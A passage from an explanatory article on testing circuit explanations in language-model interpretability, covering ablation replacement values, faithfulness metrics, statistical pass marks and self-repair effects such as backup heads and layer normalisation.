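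Li and Janson then searched for whole circuits. At 1,000 edges, the best circuit found with optimised constants had a loss 88% lower than the best found with resampling, 62% lower than with means and 32% lower than with matched prompts. They also tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. With optimised constants, no circuit of the same size had a loss more than 29% lower than the manual circuit's. With the other replacements, the search found smaller circuits with losses 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method because they think the manual circuit probably contains most of the important components.

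A replacement value that does little damage can still make a test inaccurate. A constant can't provide the answer to a particular prompt, but it can provide anything that all the prompts share, such as a push towards names in general. An explanation that omits the components responsible for producing a name could then pass a sufficiency test. Less damaging replacements make sufficiency tests easier to pass but necessity tests harder, because in a necessity test ablating the circuit has to destroy the behaviour.

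Li and Janson also used optimised constants in causal tracing, a method for finding where a network retrieves a fact. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the experimenter corrupts the tokens for "Eiffel Tower", restores some of the network's clean activations and measures how far the probability of "Paris" recovers. Earlier researchers had corrupted the tokens with noise. In GPT-2-XL, noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, and an optimised constant cut it to 8.7%.

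Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability with noise and 42.6% with constants. In the middle of the network, around layers 15 to 23, the average was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with constants. The results with constants therefore suggest that fewer layers matter. Li and Janson trained the constants to maximize recovery, which may explain part of the higher peak but can't explain the lower values in the middle layers. Nobody has independently established where GPT-2-XL recalls these facts, so the results with constants aren't necessarily more accurate.

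### An edge that belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation

In the fraction model, the head reads the marks from the MLP layer, but it also has a direct connection to the input, from which it uses only each token's position. Miller and colleagues used this connection to show that the right circuit depends on the replacement value.

The position information is the same on every input, because the third token is always in position 3. Resampling the edge therefore puts back the same information, and the model still outputs the right fractions, so the edge counts as unnecessary under this test. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so the edge counts as necessary. Mean ablation keeps the information if the tester averages separately for each position, but erases it if the tester uses a single average over all positions.

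The developers of ACDC had tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this model and on another compiled model that reverses a sequence. Their answer key contained the edges the models need under zero ablation, but the algorithms searched by resampling or by approximating it. The algorithms were therefore penalized for leaving out edges that made no difference in their searches. Miller and colleagues changed the answer key to the edges needed under resampling and had all three algorithms ablate edges. All three then recovered the circuits perfectly.

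Redwood Research would say that resampling gives the right answer here. It argues that when researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that it carries no task-relevant information about the particular input. They rarely mean that the network doesn't use the component's output at all, which they could test by inserting enormous numbers. The network may still rely on the component's values having their usual distribution. Replacing the values with zeros or means removes that distribution, so in Redwood Research's view it tests a slightly different network.

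Miller and colleagues think that the ablation partly defines the task. The edge belongs in the circuit if working out token positions is part of computing the fraction, but not if the positions are given. They make the same point about the indirect-object circuit. A researcher who wants to include whatever makes the network output a name should use zeros, and one who wants to know how it picks the right name should use means.

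Redwood Research's argument is convincing for the claim it describes, and the case where only the size matters shows how testing that claim with zeros or means can give the wrong result. But an explainer may be making a different claim. If an AI system writes that the fraction model's head uses token positions to decide what to average, it is claiming that the edge matters, and ordinary resampling can't check this. Miller and colleagues are therefore right that the tester must first decide which claim to test. However, their advice to use zeros for the broader task has a weakness, since a network may fail under zero ablation simply because zeros are so unlike its normal activations.

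### Which prompts supply the values

A tester can broaden the task without using zeros by taking replacement values from a wider set of prompts. Values from other prompts that call for a name preserve the information that the answer is a name, while values from ordinary web text remove most of it. "Mean ablation" and "resample ablation" therefore don't fully describe a test unless the tester also says which prompts supplied the values.

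A task about years shows how much the choice matters. GPT-2 small completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with two digits that should be greater than 12. Researchers usually take the replacement values from the same sentence with the first year changed to one ending in "01", which removes the lower limit because practically any two digits are then valid. If the year were 1850 instead, the inserted activations could push the network towards endings above 50. The ablated network would then have a wrong limit instead of none, which is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense.

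Matched prompts like these reduce contradictions because almost every token stays the same. Li and Janson say this is the main reason researchers use them so widely, but they also see two drawbacks. Someone has to design the matched prompts for each task, and some tasks may have no good ones. A matched prompt also depends on the original, so it can leak useful information about the original. In the example about years, both sentences contain the same century.

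For mean ablation, the number of prompts matters too. Suppose the tester estimates A's mean in the cancelling pair from *n* randomly chosen inputs. The estimate is usually a little above or below 0, and the expected squared error is

1 + 1/*n*.

Averaging over one input is the same as resampling, and the error is 2. The error falls to 1.14 with seven inputs and 1.01 with 100. An average over a few prompts still contains information specific to those prompts, so it behaves partly like resampling.

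Real scores follow the same pattern. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven prompts for each sentence template. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit's score rose steadily as they added prompts to the average. A circuit that narrowly fails could therefore pass if the tester enlarges the dataset, without any change to the circuit or the network.

### Unnatural internal states

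Resampling inserts only values that the component produces, but the combination of values can still be unnatural. For example, resampling can make A and B differ in the cancelling pair.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that if an experimenter swaps coordinates between a network's natural states enough times, some swaps will produce states outside the natural region. The exception is a region shaped like a box lined up with the coordinates, where every combination can occur naturally. Suppose instead that each state has two coordinates and the natural states fill a circle of radius *r*. The states (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is about 1.41*r* from the centre and so outside the circle.

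Leaving the natural region is sometimes harmless. If the later layers ignore the difference, the output is the same as it would have been without it. The danger is that the unnatural state may activate a part of the network that real inputs never activate. Grant and colleagues give an example with two classes of input, each with two possible internal states:

- Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
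- Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

Three units read these numbers, and the network answers "A" if their outputs add up to more than zero. One of the units computes

*u* = max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄),

where *h*₁ to *h*₄ are the four numbers. It outputs 0 for all four natural states, and the other two units do the work of recognising class A.

An experimenter tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The two units that normally detect class A output 0, but *u* becomes 0.5, so the network outputs "A". This is the intended output, but it comes from a unit that never contributes to it on a real input.

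Ordinary ablations can activate the same unit. For example, an ablation might replace only the first number in the class A state (0, 1, 1, 0). Resampling might insert the 1 from the other A state, which gives (1, 1, 1, 0) and raises *u* to 1. Mean ablation inserts 0.25, the average of the first number over all four states, and raises *u* to 0.25. Zero ablation changes nothing because the number is already 0. So resampling can disturb a network more than zero ablation does, even though it inserts values the network actually produces.

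Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in trained networks, using three common types of intervention. Each produced internal states further from the natural ones than natural states are from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the conclusions of those experiments wrong. However, the right output alone is weak evidence that the network reached it by its normal route. An intervention may also leave the answer unchanged on the tested prompts but change it on others.

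Grant and colleagues recommend that experimenters report how far their interventions move the network from its natural states and repeat the interventions in different contexts. A tester can also check whether an intervention activates units that stay silent on real inputs. When intervening on learned directions, Grant and colleagues trained the directions to produce more natural states. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this kept the interventions about as accurate as before. They say this training lowers the risk of activating hidden parts of the network but doesn't remove it.

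### Mean ablation in weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI researchers have used mean ablation to find some of the smallest circuits so far. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made its role easier to trace.

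Gao and colleagues tested 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they used an algorithm to search for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task with every other node fixed at its average. These nodes are much smaller than heads and are often single neurons. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well, and the one for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 edges. The networks did badly when Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuits, so the circuits also passed the necessity test.

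Gao and colleagues averaged over the whole training dataset, not just prompts for the task. A circuit therefore can't rely on the averages to supply what is special about the task's prompts, which makes the test broader than one that averages over matched prompts. But Gao and colleagues write that mean ablation is "not a perfect measure of faithfulness" and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

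Some of their best evidence doesn't depend on ablation. One circuit determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. According to their explanation, an attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, as the head in the fraction model averages its marks. If so, a long list should dilute the signal and make the network leave out the second bracket. The intact network did make this mistake on long nested lists.

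A later replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that zeros usually gave even smaller circuits than means, so its author used zeros for the remaining experiments. These circuits did well on their tasks but often worked differently from the full network:

- The search found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It was over 95% accurate with about 30 nodes. Choosing between "he" and "she" took about 10.
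- In the full network, one head attended strongly to the name. In the circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly, and the circuit succeeded only because its remaining nodes hardly responded to anything except names.
- Some nodes changed roles. One responded to male names in the full network and to female names in the circuit.

Part of the reason is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the network uses it. Removing most nodes makes the stream smaller, so layer normalisation amplifies whatever remains, and a weak signal can become strong enough to decide the answer. With the scaling fixed at its original values, the circuits needed many more nodes to do equally well.

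The author suggests that means might have given more faithful circuits, although the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" would then have needed about 100 nodes. The post doesn't repeat the checks with means, so it is unclear how much means would have helped. A commenter pointed out that, with either method, a search can remove several important nodes whose errors happen to cancel, like A and B when both become 0. The commenter proposed ablating random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead of always ablating all of them. This would sometimes remove only A or only B and reveal the error.

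### Matching the replacement to the claim

Before running a test, the tester should write down what the circuit may take as given, then choose a replacement that keeps this and removes everything else:

| The explanation claims that | Suitable replacement |
|---|---|
| The network doesn't need the component's information about the prompt | Values from other prompts in the task |
| The component doesn't track one particular detail | Values from prompts that differ only in that detail |
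| The component could have a fixed output | The mean, or the best constant |
| The network could do without the component's output entirely | Zero |

When the explanation is too vague to determine which replacement to use, it helps to try several, because differences in their results may suggest why the behaviour breaks. If zeros break the behaviour but means don't, the network may depend on the component's constant part. If means break it but resampling doesn't, the network may depend on the component's usual size or spread. If resampling does more damage than means, the inserted values may be inconsistent with those of other components.

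Some claims need a specially chosen replacement. To test the claim that the fraction model's head uses token positions, the tester could take the input (c, x, a) and give the head the position signal for position 1 when it computes the output at position 3. If the claim is right, the head should leave the "x" at position 2 out of its average, and the output at position 3 should fall from 1/3 to 0.

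## Choosing the metric and the pass mark

After choosing the replacement values, the tester runs the ablated network on every prompt and gets a logit for each token in the vocabulary. A metric reduces all of these logits to one number, and the circuit passes if that number meets the pass mark. The same circuit can pass under one metric and fail under another.

### What each metric measures and misses

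As before, *M* is the full network and *F* is the same network with everything outside the circuit ablated. *P*_M and *P*_F are the probabilities that *M* and *F* assign to a token, and *L* is a loss.

| Metric | Formula | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference recovered | 100 × (*F*_right − *F*_wrong) / (*M*_right − *M*_wrong) | 100% |
| Probability of the right answer | *P*_F(right) | The same as *P*_M(right) |
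| KL divergence | Sum over all tokens *t* of *P*_M(*t*) × log(*P*_M(*t*) / *P*_F(*t*)) | 0 |
| Accuracy | Share of prompts on which *F* ranks the right answer first | The same as for *M* |
| Loss recovered (causal scrubbing) | 100 × (*L*_shuffled − *L*_scrubbed) / (*L*_shuffled − *L*_M) | 100% |

The logit difference compares only two tokens. If an ablation lowers the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same large amount, the network may start to predict "the", but the circuit still scores 100%. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, count this as an advantage. A head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't help to choose between them, so they don't want it in the indirect-object circuit. Ignoring such heads becomes a problem if the explanation is also meant to cover how the network predicts that a name should come next.

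Probability is bounded between 0 and 1, so near either end it changes little when the logits change. When only two answers are plausible, a logit difference of 8 gives the right one a probability of 99.97%, and a difference of 4 still gives it 98%. A circuit could therefore lose half of the network's logit difference and still give the right answer almost the same probability.

KL divergence compares the whole distributions, so it would catch the switch to "the". But it doesn't show the direction of an error. Suppose the full network gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%. A circuit that gives "Mary" 97% and one that gives it 78% both have a divergence of about 0.05. KL divergence also counts changes unrelated to the task, such as a shift in probability between two irrelevant words.

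Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the logit difference. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.1 on prompts where the network's is 4 can be just as accurate as the network. Accuracy is also based on the right answer rather than the network's answer, so a circuit that leaves out the cause of the network's mistakes scores better than one that reproduces them. The tester can avoid this second problem by counting how often the circuit and the network give the same answer.

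Causal scrubbing's percentage depends heavily on its zero point, the loss after shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs. A confident network does very badly when its answers are matched to the wrong inputs, so this loss is high and even a poor model can score well. For the parenthesis checker, the most detailed explanation's loss of 1.22 and score of 72% imply a shuffled loss of about 4.4, if the intact network's loss was close to 0. The model that gives every string a 26% chance of being balanced has a loss of 0.57, so it would score about 87% without using its input, almost as much as the first explanation's 88%. Opposite errors can also cancel out in the score.

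### Changing only the metric or the corruption

Zhang and Nanda reran published experiments with one choice changed at a time. One of these was causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, which corrupts the subject of a sentence, such as "Eiffel Tower", to find where the network retrieves a fact about it. For this, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at one token position. Earlier researchers had concluded that the network processes such facts mainly at the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at that token by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens:

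| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject, such as the Colosseum | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the tester adds noise, the last token looks more important than the middle ones if the metric is probability, but less important if it is the logit difference.

The corruption method also affected the results. When Zhang and Nanda restored layers at the last token only, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while swapping in another subject produced hardly any. The maximum with noise was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they restored together. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, the swapped prompts gave the sharper peak, and Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that noise exaggerates the effect.

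Zhang and Nanda also repeated the search for heads in the indirect-object circuit, using 500 prompts. They changed the second "John" to "Mary", restored one head at a time, and counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. With the logit difference or KL divergence as the metric, the search found both heads that push against the right answer, but with probability it missed one of them. The original right answer had an average probability of only 3% on the corrupted prompts, so restoring one of these heads could lower it by at most 3 percentage points. A head had to lower it by 2.7 points to count, and the missed head lowered it by 2.2. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.05%, and the search found neither head using probability but still found both using the logit difference.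 A tester who relied on probability could therefore accept an explanation that leaves these heads out.

Noise caused a different error. It made one early head appear to hurt the network's performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps by detecting the repeated name. The noise seems to have disrupted how the heads work as well as removing information. The name mover heads normally put 58% of their attention on the right name, but with noise they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other.

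Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference and swapped tokens where possible. The results still depend on which tokens the tester swaps. They found only one of the three name movers when they swapped the second "John", but all three under almost every method they tried when they swapped the first "John" and "Mary".

### A perfect average that fits no prompt

Suppose a tester runs a circuit on two prompts:

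| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network's logit difference | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Logit difference recovered | 50% | 300% | 175% |

Dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the network's gives a score of 100%, while averaging the percentages for the two prompts gives 175%. Neither score shows that the circuit's logit difference is off by 2 on both prompts.

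The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the indirect-object circuit is a ratio of averages. Miller and colleagues got a substantially higher score when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Scores this high occur when the full network hardly prefers either name. If its logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000%.

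The scores also varied widely among ordinary prompts. They were consistently higher when the repeated name came first, as in "John and Mary … John", than when it came second. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual prompts. They argue that a good circuit's score should vary little from prompt to prompt. If it varies a lot, the researchers may have chosen a set of components whose very high and very low scores balance out in the average.

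The tester can prevent this cancellation by measuring the error on each prompt before averaging:

error = E[ |*m*(*F*(*x*)) − *m*(*M*(*x*))| ],

where *m* is the logit difference. In the example, the error is 2, which is large beside the network's average of 2.5. This measure also stays stable when the network's own logit difference is close to zero, because nothing is divided by it.

### Thresholds and random circuits

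The simplest pass mark is a fixed threshold, such as 90%, but how hard it is to reach depends on the rest of the test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text. They scored each circuit in two ways, once keeping every connection that leaves the circuit's components and once keeping only the connections the search had selected. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher with the first method, so a circuit could pass a 90% threshold with that method and fail badly with the second.

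The tester can compare the score of an explainer's circuit with the scores of random circuits of the same size. If the explainer's circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference and random circuits keep 80%, the explainer's selection adds little. Their sizes need to be measured in the same unit. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, measures size by counting connections. If a circuit includes a whole component, *MIB* counts all of that component's outgoing connections.

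Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. The null hypothesis, which the tester keeps unless the data make it implausible, is that the circuit being tested is more faithful than a random one less than 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues build each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it has enough edges. They draw 100 random circuits and use a 5% significance level, so the circuit being tested must beat at least 96 to pass. With fewer than 29 random circuits, it couldn't pass even by beating all of them.

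Shi and colleagues tested four circuits from trained networks: the indirect-object circuit, the circuit for years, a circuit that completes Python documentation, and an induction circuit. The first two were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the network's edges, and the other two beat random circuits with 30% of the edges. These results make it very unlikely that the circuits are arbitrary. But random circuits are fairly easy to beat, because a random circuit can have most of the network's edges and still lack one that the behaviour depends on.

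Shi and colleagues also tested whether ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random one of equal size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network, and all but the documentation circuit passed when they came from the whole network. Oddly, for the indirect-object and year circuits, replacing every activation in the network with values from matched prompts did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This did not happen when the activations were replaced with zeros. They conclude that the damage from ablating a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

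### Testing for an ideal circuit

Shi and colleagues also designed three stricter tests. In each, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes unless the test rejects that hypothesis.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Trained-network circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit scores higher than the full network on between 40% and 60% of prompts | None |
| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the score on a prompt is unrelated to the full network's score on it | Induction |
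| Minimality | Removing any edge from the circuit usually matters more than removing an edge added at random | Induction, possibly documentation |

Two compiled circuits, including the one in the fraction model, passed all three tests. The paper is inconsistent about whether the documentation circuit passed the minimality test. It is listed as a pass in the main text, but according to an appendix, fewer than half of its edges mattered significantly more than random ones. The failures on minimality were large. Shi and colleagues could delete about half of the edges in the year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

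On the equivalence test, the indirect-object circuit came closest, scoring higher than the full network on 24% of prompts, compared with only 3% for the induction circuit. But the result depends only on which score is higher, not by how much. A circuit that was 0.001 below the network on every prompt would fail. The circuit with logit differences of 2 and 3 would do perfectly, because it is below the network on one prompt and above it on the other.

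When the null hypothesis is that the circuit succeeds, a small sample makes it easier to pass. A circuit that beats the network on 2 of 10 prompts passes the equivalence test, because an equivalent circuit could do that badly by chance (*p* ≈ 0.18), but one that beats it on 24 of 100 clearly fails (*p* < 0.001). In the comparison with random circuits, too little data makes a circuit fail instead. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

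A tester can deal with this by calculating how large a difference the test is likely to detect, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did. They found no reliable evidence that circuits extracted with common and rare tokens compute different things. Their test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy difference of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so smaller differences could have gone unnoticed.

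### Scoring circuits of many sizes

Automated searches usually rank a network's edges by importance, and someone then has to decide where to cut off the list. *MIB* avoids this choice by scoring a search method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them. At each size, the faithfulness of the circuit *C* is

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)).

Here *N* is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. The measure *m* is the logit difference between the right answer to the prompt and the right answer to its matched prompt. Subtracting *m*(∅) can change the score a lot, because values from the matched prompt push the network towards that prompt's answer. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full network, −4 with everything ablated and 2 for the circuit. The circuit keeps half of the full network's logit difference, but *f* is 6/8, or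 75%.

The benchmark combines the results at different sizes into two scores. The integrated circuit performance ratio is

CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*C*_k) d*k*,

and the integrated circuit-model distance is

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*_k)| d*k*,

where *k* is the share of the network's edges in the circuit. Higher is better for CPR, while 0 is best for CMD.

Faithfulness above 100% improves a method's CPR but worsens its CMD. Suppose one method finds circuits that match the network at every size, which gives a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. A second method leaves out the components that push against the right answer until the circuit contains half of the network. Its circuits have a faithfulness of 150% up to that size and 100% after it, which gives a CPR of 1.25 and a CMD of 0.25.

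According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR may be more useful for finding circuits that make a network do well on a task, and CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour. CMD suits explanations because it counts a faithfulness of 130% as being as much of an error as 70%. *MIB*'s results and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which compares ways of ranking components in Llama 3.1, use CMD. However, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method can get a worse CMD for correctly identifying strong harmful components and including them in its circuits, because they lower the circuits' faithfulness.

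In *MIB*'s tests, random circuits had a CMD of between 0.68 and 0.75. Patching every edge separately scored 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, but 0.49 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, another small model. A faster method that estimates the effects from gradients scored 0.03 in GPT-2 small and 0.02 in Qwen-2.5. The slower method may have done worse because it was too slow to run on as many examples. It also measures each edge alone, which can poorly predict the effect when many edges are patched together.

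CPR and CMD both give most of their weight to large circuits. Half of the integral comes from circuits with more than half of the network's edges, and less than 1% comes from circuits with under 1% of them. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 1% and everything from 2% upwards would still have a CMD of about 0.01. Yet the smallest circuits are the easiest for a person or an AI system to explain. Both scores are meant for comparing search methods. A tester judging one explanation needs the faithfulness of that circuit at its own size.

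### Fixing the test in advance

Like the other choices in the test, the metric and the pass mark should be settled before the tester sees any scores. Shi and colleagues warn that their tests are open to p-hacking, which means trying variations until one gives the wanted result. For the indirect-object explanation, a plan written in advance might look like this:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Metric | The average per-prompt error in the logit difference, with KL divergence to check that the network still predicts a name |
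| Direction | Ablate everything outside the circuit, and count a score above the full network's as an error |
| Sample size | 300 new prompts, half with the repeated name first |
| Pass mark | An error below 20% of the network's average logit difference, and lower than that of at least 96 out of 100 random circuits of equal size |
| Worst prompts | The share of prompts on which only the circuit prefers the wrong name, and the error on the worst 5%, separately for each name order |

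The 20% is a judgement about how much error the reader can accept, and a statistical test can't determine it. The sample size depends on how rare a failure the tester wants to catch. If the circuit scores the right name above the wrong one on all 300 prompts, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of prompts of this kind. With 30 prompts, the same result would rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

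The prompts should also be new to the explainer. *MIB* keeps a private test set for this reason, and its indirect-object prompts use names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

If the worst prompts all have the repeated name in second place, the explanation may be right about one name order and wrong about the other. The explainer can then narrow the claim to the order where it holds, and the tester should check the narrower claim on new prompts.

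## When the network repairs itself after an ablation

An important part of a network can miss the pass mark for a necessity test, because removing it may do little damage. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over the copying. Researchers call this self-repair, meaning that later components change their output after an ablation in ways that make up for some of the loss.

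### Direct and total effect

A component can affect the output directly, by writing to the residual stream that the network later converts into logits, or indirectly, through later components that read what it wrote. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate the two. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when later components are free to respond. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps the output it had before the ablation. Written as losses, with *z̃* as the replacement value and *m* as the logit difference,

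total effect = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* | do(*z* = *z̃*)),

direct effect = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* | do(*z* = *z̃*, all other components = their values on *x*)).

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the gap between them:

self-repair = direct effect − total effect.

A tester can estimate a component's direct effect without ablating anything, by applying the logit lens to the component's output and keeping the final normalisation at its original scale.

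Suppose a head adds 2.0 to a logit difference of 3.5. When the tester ablates it, some backup heads raise their combined contribution from 0.3 to 1.7:

| Contribution to the logit difference | Full network | Head ablated | Head and backups ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup heads | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Everything else | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.2 |

The head's direct effect is 2.0, but ablating it has a total effect of only 0.6 because the backups restore 1.4. If the tester requires ablating an important head to have a total effect of at least 1.0, the necessity test will reject the explanation that this head copies the right name to the output, even though the explanation is correct.

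The gap is a net figure because ablating the head can also damage later components that depend on its output. That damage can cancel out the repair, so a gap of zero doesn't prove that no repair took place.

### From backup heads to ordinary text

Wang and colleagues identified eight backup heads by ablating the name movers and looking for the heads that then had the strongest direct influence on the output. Before the ablation, four of these heads resembled the name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first mention of the wrong name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

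*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of these backups. In its version of the experiment, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. This is better evidence than the rise alone, because it shows that the network's answer depended on the backups' response.

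Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, had made GPT-2 small robust to missing heads. Dropout may have contributed there, but self-repair doesn't require it, because McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They ablated the model's layers one at a time on 1,209 prompts about facts, using values from 15 other prompts for each. When they ablated a layer in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from a later attention layer increasing its contribution, which they named the Hydra effect. The rest came from MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the most likely token and now lowered it less.

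Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and prompts about facts are a narrow sample of text, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text. They used a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data and smaller samples for some other models. They examined each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, in models from several families.

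The amount of repair varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes later components restored almost nothing, and sometimes they restored more than the head had contributed, so the network did better without the head. A tester therefore can't correct a necessity test by assuming that later components repair a fixed share of every loss, such as 70%.

### Suppression, erasure and normalisation

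The loss from an ablation can also shrink without any backup taking over. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a type of head that attends to an earlier copy of the token the network is about to predict and lowers that token's logit. When the name movers raise the logit for "Mary", such a head lowers it. If a tester ablates the name movers, the head has less to suppress, so it lowers the logit by a smaller amount.

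Suppose a head adds 2.0 and a later suppressor always removes 70% of that, or 1.4. Ablating the head has a total effect of 0.6, the same as in the example with backups. Here, though, 0.6 is all the head was adding to the final answer, because the suppressor was already removing the rest. We can't tell from the total effect alone which mechanism is at work.

Rushing and Nanda found that individual MLP neurons do something similar, which they call anti-erasure. These neurons partly erase what an earlier head wrote, and erase less once that head is ablated. A few of them can do much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most helpful neuron in the last layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens tested. But the neurons that help differ from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful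 on more than 16% of tokens, so an explanation can't just list a fixed set of repair neurons.

Layer normalisation contributes as well, even if no later head or neuron changes, by amplifying what an ablation leaves, as it did in the circuits from weight-sparse transformers. Let *S* be the scale by which it divides the residual stream in the full network, and *S*′ the scale after the ablation, which is usually smaller. For a head in the last layer of a model where nothing else can respond, Rushing and Nanda derive

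change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct contribution.

If a token has a logit of 12, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27, so normalisation alone makes up nearly half of the loss. The effect depends on the metric. For a logit difference of 3.5, the same 2% rescaling adds back only 0.07.

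Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They had to cap each token's figure between 0% and 100% to get a usable average, and they treat the estimate as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement. The change in the normalisation scale also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, the scale fell on 91% of tokens with resampled values, 99% with means and 100% with zeros.

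### Measurements in newer and larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair into its sources on the indirect-object task:

fall in logit difference = direct contribution removed − suppression released − increase from other components − effect of normalisation.

Ablating the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name lowered the logit difference, but the network repaired 0.97 of the drop. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32, other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14.

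Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. When an ablation removed a contribution of 0.5 to the logit difference, the smallest model made up for all of the loss and slightly more, while the largest still lost 0.38. Part of the reason is that the smallest model's suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 from the logit difference, compared with 0.2 in the largest, so they can offset more of the loss by subtracting less. A necessity test that misleads in a small model may therefore work better in a larger one. It's unclear how far this trend extends, since the study covered only one task and no models above 12 billion parameters.

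Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, challenge the idea that backups switch on in response to damage. They had Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' signal gradually, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to its value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). They measured how much each of 81 later neurons and directions contributed to the verdict, and fitted

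contribution = own part + γλ.

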